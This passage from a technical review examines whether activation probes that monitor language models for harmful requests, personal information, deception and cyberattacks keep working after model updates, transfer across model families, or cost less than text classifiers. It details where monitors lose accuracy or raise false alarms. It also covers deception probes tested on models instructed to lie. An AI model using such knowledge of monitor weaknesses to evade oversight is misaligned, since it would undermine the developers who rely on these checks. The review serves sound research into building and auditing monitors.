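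Part of this contrast comes from the AUC scale, which is compressed near 1. For its AUC to fall by 0.05, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 36% of its class separation, but one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Converted in the same way, the median changes are losses of roughly 8% for refusal, 12% for high stakes and for harmful requests, and 31% for personal information. Personal information probes were still the most fragile, but by a factor of about four instead of seven.

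Duan offers two possible explanations but didn't test either. One is that personal information may occupy directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces it, as in the example with a spread of 10 on the other coordinate. The other is that two of the seven fine-tuned versions were trained specifically to rewrite text containing personal information.

The cells provide less evidence than their number suggests. Groups of five cells differ only in which 85% of the training examples the probe was trained on, and all the cells come from two models. Duan's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the cells as independent. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large enough that it would still be clear with wider intervals, and it appeared in both models.

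The change in a probe's AUC after an update was partly predictable. Duan trained a second set of models to forecast it from information available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the property and the probe's original AUC. For types of update missing from their training data, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of averages. For an unseen language model, the forecasts were hardly better than the table (0.67 compared with 0.64).

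### Repairing a probe without labels

Fine-tuning usually moved the model's representation of the monitored property without erasing it. Across 42 cells, probes that Duan refitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Refitting needs labelled examples, but Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. As McCann did with separately trained models, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions and fitted a matrix A that best maps the new activations h′ to the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to Ah′. Storing Aᵀw as the probe's new weights has the same effect, so the monitor runs as fast as before. The same matrix works for every linear probe at that layer.

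Duan tested this on 216 cells from three of the updates. In 105 of them, the frozen probe didn't need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, including 51 of the 54 privacy cells. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That is a low standard, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful requests to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Using a random rotation, or pairing each prompt's new activations with another prompt's old ones, made the probes much worse, so realignment needs old and new activations from the same prompts.

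The method needs access to the activations of both models. A developer who updates its own model has this access, but an auditor who receives only the new version doesn't.

### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos tested larger updates and found much smaller losses. Tsatsos fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a *distilled* reasoning model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1. In the table, the rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's. A model's *safety direction* is the difference between its average activations for unsafe and safe prompts.

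| Base model and successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model (AUC) | Base probe on successor (AUC) | Successor's own probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
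| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The largest loss was 0.011, and five of the eight probes did better on the successor than on the model they came from. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that Tsatsos never used for training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The individual estimates are uncertain. For one distilled model, a loss of 0.045 is within the stated margin of error. The true margins are wider than the stated ones because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training prompts.

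A refitted probe would still have been 0.006 to 0.033 better than the transferred one, because harmful requests were easier to detect in the successors than in the base models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly reports that probes that detect true statements made fewer errors on the later versions of OLMo 3 than on its base model, regardless of the number of training labels.

The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the class separation, more than the 82–86% that cos θ predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't use, but calls the pattern exploratory because it is based on four models. On the chat models, the separation kept was sometimes higher than predicted and sometimes lower.

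Distillation turned directions unrelated to safety by about as much as it turned the safety direction. Tsatsos tested 38 of them, built from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Reinforcement learning alone had little effect in a preliminary run. Models that developers had trained this way from the same bases had almost the same activations as the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

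### What the transferred probes detect

A probe that only recognises alarming words would also keep working after an update, since the words stay the same. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on short sequences of characters in the prompts, without activations. On XSTest its AUC was 0.728, which was 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes, so the probes used more than the wording. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.640, while the base models' probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. Llama's probe beat the classifier by only 0.03.

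The probes also raised many false alarms on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At the default threshold of 0, they flagged 29–42% of these prompts, compared with 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

After distillation, the false alarm rate on those harmless prompts rose to 38–68%, although the AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042. The probe still ranked the prompts about as well as before, but its original threshold no longer suited the updated model.

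### Changes in how a model uses its activations

An update can also change a model's answers while a probe's accuracy stays the same. Laubrock asked six base models and their later versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, with a median d′ of 1.35 (an AUC of about 0.83) even for the hardest texts, short chat messages. The models' own answers were often no better than chance, and some models ranked the texts the wrong way round. Training after the base stage lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average.

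By contrast, later training improved the models' answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", without changing the probes' accuracy. In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, refitted probes already recognised the true statements perfectly, but the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 and −0.88. After the models were trained to imitate example answers, d′ rose to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest value the test could register. A developer who watched only the probes would have missed this large change in the models' behaviour.

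To locate these changes, Laubrock copied activations between the base and later versions of each model as it processed a prompt. For the authorship question, copying the text's activations at the middle layer had no effect. Copying those at the positions after the text, where the prompt asks the question and the model forms its answer, transferred the whole difference between the versions. In the lower layers of Apertus, copying the text's activations also had some effect.

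Laubrock found the same division after moving authorship probes between base and final models without retraining them. Probes that averaged over the text lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at any depth, while probes at the last position of the prompt lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the text-averaging probes were so accurate that small losses wouldn't have shown. Such losses would have shown on the short chats, but no model lost more than 0.16 there.

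Laubrock then fine-tuned OLMo 2 with rank-16 LoRA, the same rank Duan used. Text probes again lost almost nothing. At the last position, probes for newspaper articles lost 0.22 of d′ after training on ordinary conversations, and 2.09 when the training data also included about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship questions. When the labels were random, they lost 0.86. Training a model on the question that a probe is meant to answer can therefore harm the probe's performance far more than other training, at least at this position.

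### Why Duan and Tsatsos got different results

The most obvious difference is the training data. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, the dataset that also produced Duan's most stable probes. The two studies largely agree on that dataset. Tsatsos didn't train probes on personal information or on Duan's broader set of harmful requests, so the small losses may not extend to them.

The size of the update can't explain the gap, because distillation on 800,000 examples is a much larger update than a rank-16 adapter. The choice of layer doesn't explain much either. Tsatsos picked the best layer for each probe, while Duan used six fixed layers. But when Tsatsos tested a simple difference-of-means probe at every layer, the worst loss was only 0.030.

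Token position is a more promising explanation. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, which all belong to the user's text. Duan used chat-formatted prompts and read only the final token, which normally comes after the user's text and close to the start of the answer. Laubrock found small losses at roughly the first position and large losses at roughly the second. Duan argues that position isn't responsible, because probes on the model's responses lost more AUC (0.082) than probes on the prompt (0.030). But the response also comes after the user's text, so this comparison doesn't test a probe that reads the text itself. Position can't be the only cause, since Duan's XSTest probes stayed accurate at the same token.

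How the studies report their results also matters, because Duan counts large drops in individual cells, while Tsatsos averages over eight groups of prompts. When Tsatsos used a fixed layer for the distilled Llama model, the AUC fell by 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. The drops in those two groups would both count as large by Duan's standard.

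Nobody has yet varied these factors separately. An experiment could do this by fitting each of Duan's four kinds of probe once to the user's text and once to the final token, then testing them all on the same adapters and distilled models. Averaging over eight tokens may also help by itself, because it reduces noise from individual tokens. The same experiment could test this by comparing the average with a single token from the user's text.

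## Can a probe be carried to a different model family?

A model from another family usually differs from the probe's original model in width, depth, tokeniser and activation coordinates. The probe often can't run on the new model, so researchers first have to express both models' activations in a shared representation. They can learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, train an adapter for each model that feeds a shared classifier, or describe each input by its distance from a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*.

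| Route | What the researcher fits for a new model | What the new model has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Learned linear map | A map to or from the old model | Activations for inputs that the old model also processes |
| Adapter and shared classifier | An adapter | Activations, probably with labels |
| Anchors | Nothing | Activations for the anchors |

All three routes need the new model's activations, so none of them works on a model that outsiders can only query.

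### Learned linear maps

*Model stitching* joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a simple trained map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained such maps between the residual streams of a smaller model A and a larger model B. If h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token, the maps are

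h_B ≈ U h_A + u and h_A ≈ D h_B + d.

Training minimises

‖U h_A + u − h_B‖² + ‖D h_B + d − h_A‖² + α[‖D(U h_A + u) + d − h_A‖² + ‖U(D h_B + d) + u − h_B‖²].

The first two terms make each map accurate, and the terms with α push the maps toward undoing each other. Like Procrustes alignment, this method needs no labels, but its maps can also stretch the activations and connect models of different widths.

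As in Duan's repair for updated models, a probe for model A can then run directly on model B's activations. Its weights w become Dᵀw, and its offset b becomes w·d + b. The other map converts a steering vector v to Uv.

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer on eight yes-or-no classification tasks. On average, a probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself. They also took steering vectors that change the language of a response and transferred them between Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the model's own, and for others it had almost no effect.

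The maps lose a lot of information. Chen and colleagues used them to feed the output of one model's early layers into the other model's later layers, and all six combinations predicted text worse than either original model. Going from Gemma-2-2b to Gemma-2-9b gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone and 2.36 for the large one.

The loss also varies between features. Chen and colleagues divided the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder into structural ones, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Safety probes mostly monitor semantic properties, so a particular probe may fail after transfer even if the map performs well on average.

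In all of these pairs, the two models came from the same family and shared a tokeniser. Models from different families usually have different tokenisers, so some tokens in one model have no counterpart in the other. A researcher can work around this by pairing only the final token of each prompt, but this leaves much less data for fitting the map between the models. With 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, there would be 10,000 training pairs instead of a million, while a map between two models of width 4,096 has 16.8 million weights to fit.

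### Adapters for a shared classifier

With ten models, separate maps in every direction would mean 90 maps. ACT-ViT, a system that Bar-Shalom and colleagues presented in 2025, needs only ten adapters. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe it as the closest earlier system to their own. Its structure is roughly

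score(x) = F(E_m T_m(x)),

where T_m(x) is a pooled array of model m's activations, E_m is a linear adapter for that model, and F is a classifier that all the models share. The developers train F on labelled activations from several models and datasets. A new model needs a new adapter, which has no second model's activations to imitate and so presumably has to learn from labelled examples.

### Coordinates defined by anchors

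Moschella and colleagues introduced *relative representations* in 2023 as a way to reuse parts of one network with another. The researcher chooses k anchor inputs and runs them through every model. For a new input x, each coordinate is the angle between its activations and those of one anchor:

rᵢ(x) = arccos[h(x)·h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖)].

Moschella and colleagues compared inputs by similarity, which Bakker and Louizos measure by angle. In every model, regardless of its width, k numbers then represent x, and the seventeenth is always x's similarity to the seventeenth anchor. The researcher trains a linear probe on these numbers in one model and applies it unchanged to another.

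The next table shows what happens to an input with activations (3, 2) and two anchors with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) when a second model has different coordinates.

| | Original | Rotated by 90° | First coordinate doubled | (1, 1) added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | (6, 2) | (4, 3) |
| First anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Second anchor | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
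| Angle with first anchor | 33.7° | 33.7° | 18.4° | 10.3° |
| Angle with second anchor | 56.3° | 56.3° | 71.6° | 26.6° |

The rotation moves the input and the anchors together, so the angles between them stay the same. Reflecting the activations, swapping units or multiplying everything by the same positive number also preserves the angles. Stretching some directions more than others changes them, as does adding a constant to every vector. Anchors therefore correct exactly for the rotations that a transformer's residual stream allows. Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so only experiments can show whether their angles are similar enough for a probe to transfer.

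The researcher would normally still have to decide which layers of the two models correspond. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by joining the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before computing the angles. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so even a different rotation at every layer leaves it unchanged. But they don't normalise the layers first, so if one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, its dot products count about a hundred times as much.

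### Tests on trivia, safety and mathematics

Bakker and Louizos tested probes on trivia, safety and mathematics tasks. In the trivia tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ or MMLU. The probe uses the activations just before the answer to predict either the letter the model will choose or the correct letter. In the safety task, each model responds to prompts from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, and a separate model, Llama Guard, labels the responses as safe or unsafe. The probe predicts that label from the response's activations. In the mathematics task, the probe predicts from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be correct. The anchors are training examples, 600 for safety and 300 for the other tasks.

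The trivia and safety tests used six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family, three from Qwen and one from Mistral. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each model in turn was treated as the new model, and the probes came from the others. The table's last column shows results for a single imported probe, the one that did best on the other source models. Choosing it this way requires no labels from the new model.

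| Property | Model's own ordinary probe (AUC) | Model's own anchored probe | Imported probes, average | Imported probe, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Correct letter, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct letter, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
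| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The trivia rows are for questions with two options. Anchoring alone reduced accuracy only slightly, and sometimes improved it. The selected probe for mathematics performed as well as an ordinary probe trained on the new model.

Anchored probes can be compared directly with ordinary ones on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, because both models have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Over both trivia tasks, ordinary probes moved between the two models had an average AUC of 0.480, and anchored probes had 0.940. For the correct letter alone, the averages were 0.444 and 0.887. But anchoring didn't always help. On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Mistral had an AUC of 0.429 on Llama.

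Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of the AUC above chance when results are averaged within each kind of task. On two-option TruthfulQA, the selected probe kept only 59%. AUC also makes the loss on safety tasks look smaller than it would be in use. With a threshold that flags 10% of safe responses, a model's own anchored probe caught 82% of the unsafe responses on BeaverTails and 66% on Toxic-chat, while the selected imported probes caught 64% and 53%.

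Changing the dataset along with the model had mixed effects. A probe trained on BeaverTails had an AUC of 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat responses, compared with 0.796 in the other direction. Probes trained on MATH and moved to another model reached 0.705 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which was better than ordinary probes that changed only the dataset (0.630).

### What the trivia probes may be reading

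The probes may score highly on trivia by detecting which letter the model is about to choose, rather than which letter is correct. The two usually match, because the models answered 96% of the two-option SciQ questions and 87% of the MMLU questions correctly. The selected imported probes predicted the model's own choice almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.983 to 0.999.

Imported probes for the correct letter fail on models that often choose wrongly, as we would expect if the probes mostly detect the model's choice. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, a model's accuracy and the average AUC of the probes imported into it had a rank correlation of 0.976. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 55.8% of questions correctly, and imported probes had an average AUC of 0.464. Llama-3.2-3B's own probe still worked well, so the model's activations contained information about the correct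 letter.

Results from three Llama models of different sizes fit the same explanation. The table gives AUCs for predicting the correct letter on a larger set of MMLU questions.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The 1B model's probe did far better on the 70B model than on the 1B model itself. This could be because the probe detects which answer the model chooses, and the larger model presumably chooses correctly much more often. Bakker and Louizos suggest instead that the features used by the small model's probe remain useful in larger models, while probes from larger models rely on distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the new model gets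 wrong would help decide between these explanations, because a probe that detects the model's choice would do much worse than chance on them.

The safety and mathematics tasks don't have this problem, but they allow other shortcuts. A probe that only recognised difficult problems could predict failure in several models, because the same problems tend to be difficult for all of them. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone, like the one Tsatsos used, would show how much of the transfer depends on activations.

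### Failures on newer models

Bakker and Louizos also tested the probes on three models that were not used to choose them. GPT-OSS-20B was held out for every task, while OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 were held out only for trivia and safety. The imported probes identified the correct letter in trivia with average AUCs of 0.902 to 0.944 on the three models. The other results were much less consistent.

| New model | Property | Imported probe (AUC) | Model's own anchored probe |
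|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.792 | 0.951 |
| | Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.630 | 0.856 |
| | Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.575 | 0.852 |
| | Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.669 | 0.731 |
| | Correct solution, MATH | 0.524 | 0.787 |

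The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these models rarely gave unsafe responses. Only 1.0–4.8% of responses were unsafe, or about two to ten per 200-prompt test set, and one of OLMo-3's three test sets had none. The models gave roughly 18 to 24 unsafe responses per test set on Toxic-chat. Even GPT-OSS's own probe was mediocre on that dataset, so an imported probe had less signal to detect.

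Transfer failed most clearly on mathematics. The standard error was only 0.005, and probes trained on half as much data did no better (0.531). GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, and Bakker and Louizos say its routing may have contributed to the failure, but they can't separate the effect of routing from that of the model's other differences. Trivia probes worked on GPT-OSS, so the architecture doesn't prevent transfer in general.

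The task may have differed for GPT-OSS, which ran at medium reasoning effort. Its first 128 tokens may therefore have been preliminary reasoning, while the other models had already begun to write a solution. Any answer that reached 4,096 tokens without finishing also counted as incorrect, so for a model that reasons at length, the label may partly have measured whether it reached the token limit.

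### How an imported probe can miss a decodable property

GPT-OSS's activations contained information about whether its solutions would be correct, which a linear probe trained on them could decode. A probe trained on another model can still fail on GPT-OSS even if the two models' activations share coordinates, because a property may depend on those coordinates differently in each model.

Suppose a probe uses the angles to two anchors. The first anchor is a problem on which models hesitate, and the second is one they tend to misread. In the source model, the solutions have these angles:

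| | Angle to first anchor | Angle to second anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, correct | 60° | 50° |
| Source model, incorrect | 40° | 50° |
| New model, correct | 50° | 60° |
| New model, incorrect | 50° | 40° |

The source model's errors resemble the first anchor, so its probe learns the score r₁ − 50°. Applied to the new model, this probe scores every solution 0, so its AUC is 0.5. A probe trained on the new model learns r₂ − 50° and classifies every solution correctly. The source probe fails to transfer because the models make different kinds of error, even though the anchors mean the same thing in both.

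Anchored coordinates can also differ in scale between models. In a small check by Bakker and Louizos, this hardly affected linear probes but severely affected probes with a hidden layer of 64 units. When the researchers standardised the angles with the source model's averages and spreads, the hidden-layer probes had average AUCs on other models of 0.577 for BeaverTails and 0.629 for Toxic-chat. Using statistics from the new model's anchors instead raised the AUCs to 0.765 and 0.780 without new labels.

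### A deception probe across three families

Nyoma (2026) goes further in *Rift*, claiming that anchors can let a probe for deception work across model families. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B questions about 24 facts, first plainly and then with an instruction to give a false answer as part of a role-play. Nyoma took activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model and represented each one by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral anchor prompts. A logistic regression trained on one model distinguished honest from deceptive cases in the others with an average AUC of 0.933.

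The role-play instruction appears only in the deceptive prompts, so a probe could separate the two classes by detecting that instruction. Nyoma therefore added a second format, a game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other, in a different model, had an average AUC of 0.821, so the exact wording of the role-play can't be the whole explanation. But both formats tell the model to deceive, so the probe could be detecting the instruction to deceive instead of the deception.

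The deceptive prompts were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 failed or reversed, with the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 falling from 0.96 to nearly 0. Four of the six transfer directions involve Phi-3, so the control supports the claim for only one pair of families. Nyoma notes that the filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly and considers the question unresolved for that model.

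Nyoma also standardised the similarities separately for each model. If the averages used for this come from an equal mix of honest and deceptive prompts, the method depends on a mix that wouldn't occur in ordinary use, where lies may be rare. The study is a preprint by a single author, and its three models have at most 3.8 billion parameters. It gives some reason to test the idea on larger models and on lies that nobody requested, but it is not yet good evidence for a universal deception detector.

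### Transferring interventions

Researchers have also tried to transfer steering vectors, mostly between models of different sizes in the same family. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that linear maps with an offset can carry steering vectors from small models to large ones. The paper tested two ways to steer Gemma-9b using a small model's steering vector. One mapped the vector directly. The other, which had a stronger effect, first expressed the vector as a combination of autoencoder features and then mapped the coefficients.

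*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map to the models' unembedding vectors, which convert the final residual stream into a score for each token. This uses the new model's weights, so the researcher doesn't need to collect pairs of activations. The method moved steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, and between GPT-2 models. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals. The method works only if a map fitted to the vectors that produce the final token scores also suits the intermediate layers where steering takes place.

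*PRISM* (2026), which studies language models that call external tools, transfers directions from a smaller model to its larger sibling. It runs the same harmless inputs through both and fits

h_large ≈ W h_small + b.

To limit the number of weights in the map between two models' activations, the method first reduces each model's activations to the principal components along which they vary most. A developer can build the map without harmful examples. But if the developer uses only harmless requests, the reduction may remove a direction that matters for harmful requests and hardly varies among harmless ones.

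*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a way to use one model's steering vector in another model. The method converts the second model's activations into the first model's coordinates, applies the vector there, and converts the resulting change back. It handles probes similarly. A layer in one model can correspond to several layers in the other.

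A direction that transfers as a probe may not work as an intervention. Nyoma added the difference between deceptive and honest activations to Qwen2.5-1.5B while it answered eight questions truthfully. None of the answers became a plausible lie, and strong interventions made the text incoherent.

### Do capable models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. According to Bakker and Louizos's summary, it holds that as models become more capable, they increasingly represent the same examples as similar or different. If this is right, the angles between inputs should become more alike across models, and anchored probes should transfer better.

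Bakker and Louizos tested the agreement by hiding the identities of 600 anchors and matching them across models using only their distances from one another. Their program matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random guesses. Safety probes that used the recovered matches had an AUC of 0.790, close to the 0.832 they had with the true matches. Separately trained models therefore share much of their geometry.

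The agreement was stronger between models in the same family. On Toxic-chat, the program recovered 46.8% of the anchors for pairs within a family but 5.3% for pairs from different families. On BeaverTails, the figures were 20.6% and 10.3%. Models in the same family usually have similar training data, which suggests that how alike models become depends on their data and not just their capability.

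Probes also didn't reliably transfer better between models whose anchor distances matched more closely. The rank correlation was only 0.146, and its confidence interval included zero. This may be because the comparison counts every distance equally, while a probe may depend on a few of them.

The evidence that capability produces convergence is weaker. Probes transferred best to the models that answered most accurately, which fits the hypothesis, but this could be because those models' choices were more often correct. In the safety tests, probes from other models did worse on Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B than on the smaller models in the original group, although there were few unsafe responses to test them on.

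Two models can also represent the same inputs as similar but process them very differently. Sun and Toneva, for example, found large differences in how GPT-2 and Pythia models process inputs.

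## When is access to a model's internals worth the loss of portability?

A developer who monitors a model with a probe needs access to the model's activations and has to check or refit the probe for every new version. Text classifiers and query-based explanations, such as LIME, are easier to move to a new model. A text classifier takes a prompt or reply as input and can be a small trained model or a large language model given instructions. A probe is worth the extra work if it takes less compute to run or detects something the alternatives miss.

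| | Activation probe | Text classifier or prompted language model | Query-based explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Activations | The text | Repeated queries, usually with scores |
| Cost per input | A small calculation on numbers the model has already computed | One run of a second model | Often thousands of runs of the model itself |
| Cost of moving to a new model | A check, and often refitting and a new threshold | Almost none for prompts, a check for replies | No refitting, but new queries for every explanation |
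| What it can detect | Properties decodable from the activations, including some the text doesn't show | Properties that show in the text | Which changes to the input change the output |

Query-based explanations are too slow for screening ordinary traffic. LIME runs the model on 5,000 altered copies of the input for each explanation, so a service with a million prompts a day would need five billion extra runs daily. Query-based methods are better suited to examining single disputed decisions or auditing a model before release. For continuous monitoring, the practical choice is between a probe and a text classifier.

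### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The most detailed comparison of probes and prompted models comes from Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate security questions and ordinary coding. Each probe used every token's activations from one middle layer. The team trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on data from other sources, including harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also asked three Gemini models to classify the same text.

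The team's chosen probe computes a weighted average score for every stretch of ten tokens and returns the highest, so a long harmless text can't dilute the score of a short attack. The weighted error in the table covers all the test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
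|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, because Gemini computes the activations anyway. In one caption, Kramár and colleagues claim that their probes perform better than language models, but their detailed results support this only for Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three language models. The selected probe made slightly more errors overall than Flash and Pro.

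Probes that average over the whole prompt missed most attacks in long prompts, while probes that use max pooling raised too many false alarms. One max-pooling probe missed only 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. Training an attention-pooled probe on long prompts avoided both problems, with 1.3% of attacks missed and 1.2% false alarms, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. Flash-Lite, a portable classifier, also missed more than half of the long attacks.

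Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of classifier. The system accepts the probe's score if it is very low or very high, and otherwise passes the prompt to Flash. When it passed on about 8% of inputs, the error was lower than for either classifier alone. They also report that a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Running Flash on 8% of average prompts would cost about a twelfth, so either the combination passed on mostly short prompts or the two figures describe different settings. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

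### When a probe is cheaper

The cost per input leaves out the work of preparing a probe for each release. Let F be the cost of labelling, fitting and validating a probe for one release, N the number of prompts before the next release, c the portable classifier's cost per prompt and p the probe's. The probe is cheaper if

F + pN < cN, or N > F/(c − p).

Traffic and release frequency therefore matter only through the number of prompts per release.

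Suppose labelling 5,000 examples costs $5,000, fitting the probe costs $1,000 in computing, and validating it and setting its threshold takes $4,000 of an engineer's time. F is then $10,000. Suppose also that prompts average 1,000 tokens and that a language model reads a million tokens for $0.30. Running the language model on a million prompts costs $300, and running a probe at a ten-thousandth of that price costs 3 cents. The probe and the language model cost the same at about 33 million prompts per release. A service that releases a new model every 90 days needs 370,000 prompts a day to reach that number, and one with weekly releases needs 4.8 million. This leaves out the cost of setting up the portable classifier, which the developer pays only once.

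| Assumptions | Cost per release (F) | Classifier's cost per million prompts | Prompts per release at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $10,000 | $300 | 33 million |
| Old labels reused | $5,000 | $300 | 17 million |
| Prompts ten times as long | $10,000 | $3,000 | 3.3 million |
| Prompts ten times as long, and fitting 22 times as expensive | $31,000 | $3,000 | 10 million |
| Small text classifier instead of a language model | $10,000 | $10 | 1 billion |

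A developer who monitors prompts can reuse the labels with a new model, because a harmful request stays harmful whichever model receives it. Labels for replies can't be reused, since a new model writes different replies. The last row shows that a small text classifier is cheaper than a probe for almost any service, if it is accurate enough. It may not be, as with Tsatsos's text-only baseline, which ranked prompts less accurately than the probes did.

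False alarms can matter more than computing costs. In a million ordinary prompts, the selected Gemini probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 and Flash about 3,000. The probe saves $300, so if each of the 4,000 extra false alarms costs more than 7.5 cents in staff time or lost customers, the saving disappears. But another probe in the same study, designed by an automated search, flagged only 0.1% of ordinary prompts. The combined system can also reduce false alarms, and consulting the language model on 8% of prompts would add only about $24 per million prompts.

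A portable classifier is more likely to be the cheaper option when a developer runs many models. Suppose a company hosts 20 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with 5 million prompts per release. Using a language model as the classifier would cost $30,000 for all 20 versions. Fitting a separate probe to each version would cost $105,000, made up of $5,000 for a shared set of labels and $5,000 per version. If one probe worked on all 20 versions after a $1,000 check on each of the other 19, the total would be $29,000. The cheaper option can therefore depend on how often updates make a probe inaccurate. Anchored probes would also avoid refitting, but a developer would still have to check them, because they often lose accuracy on a new model.

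### The same audit with and without internals

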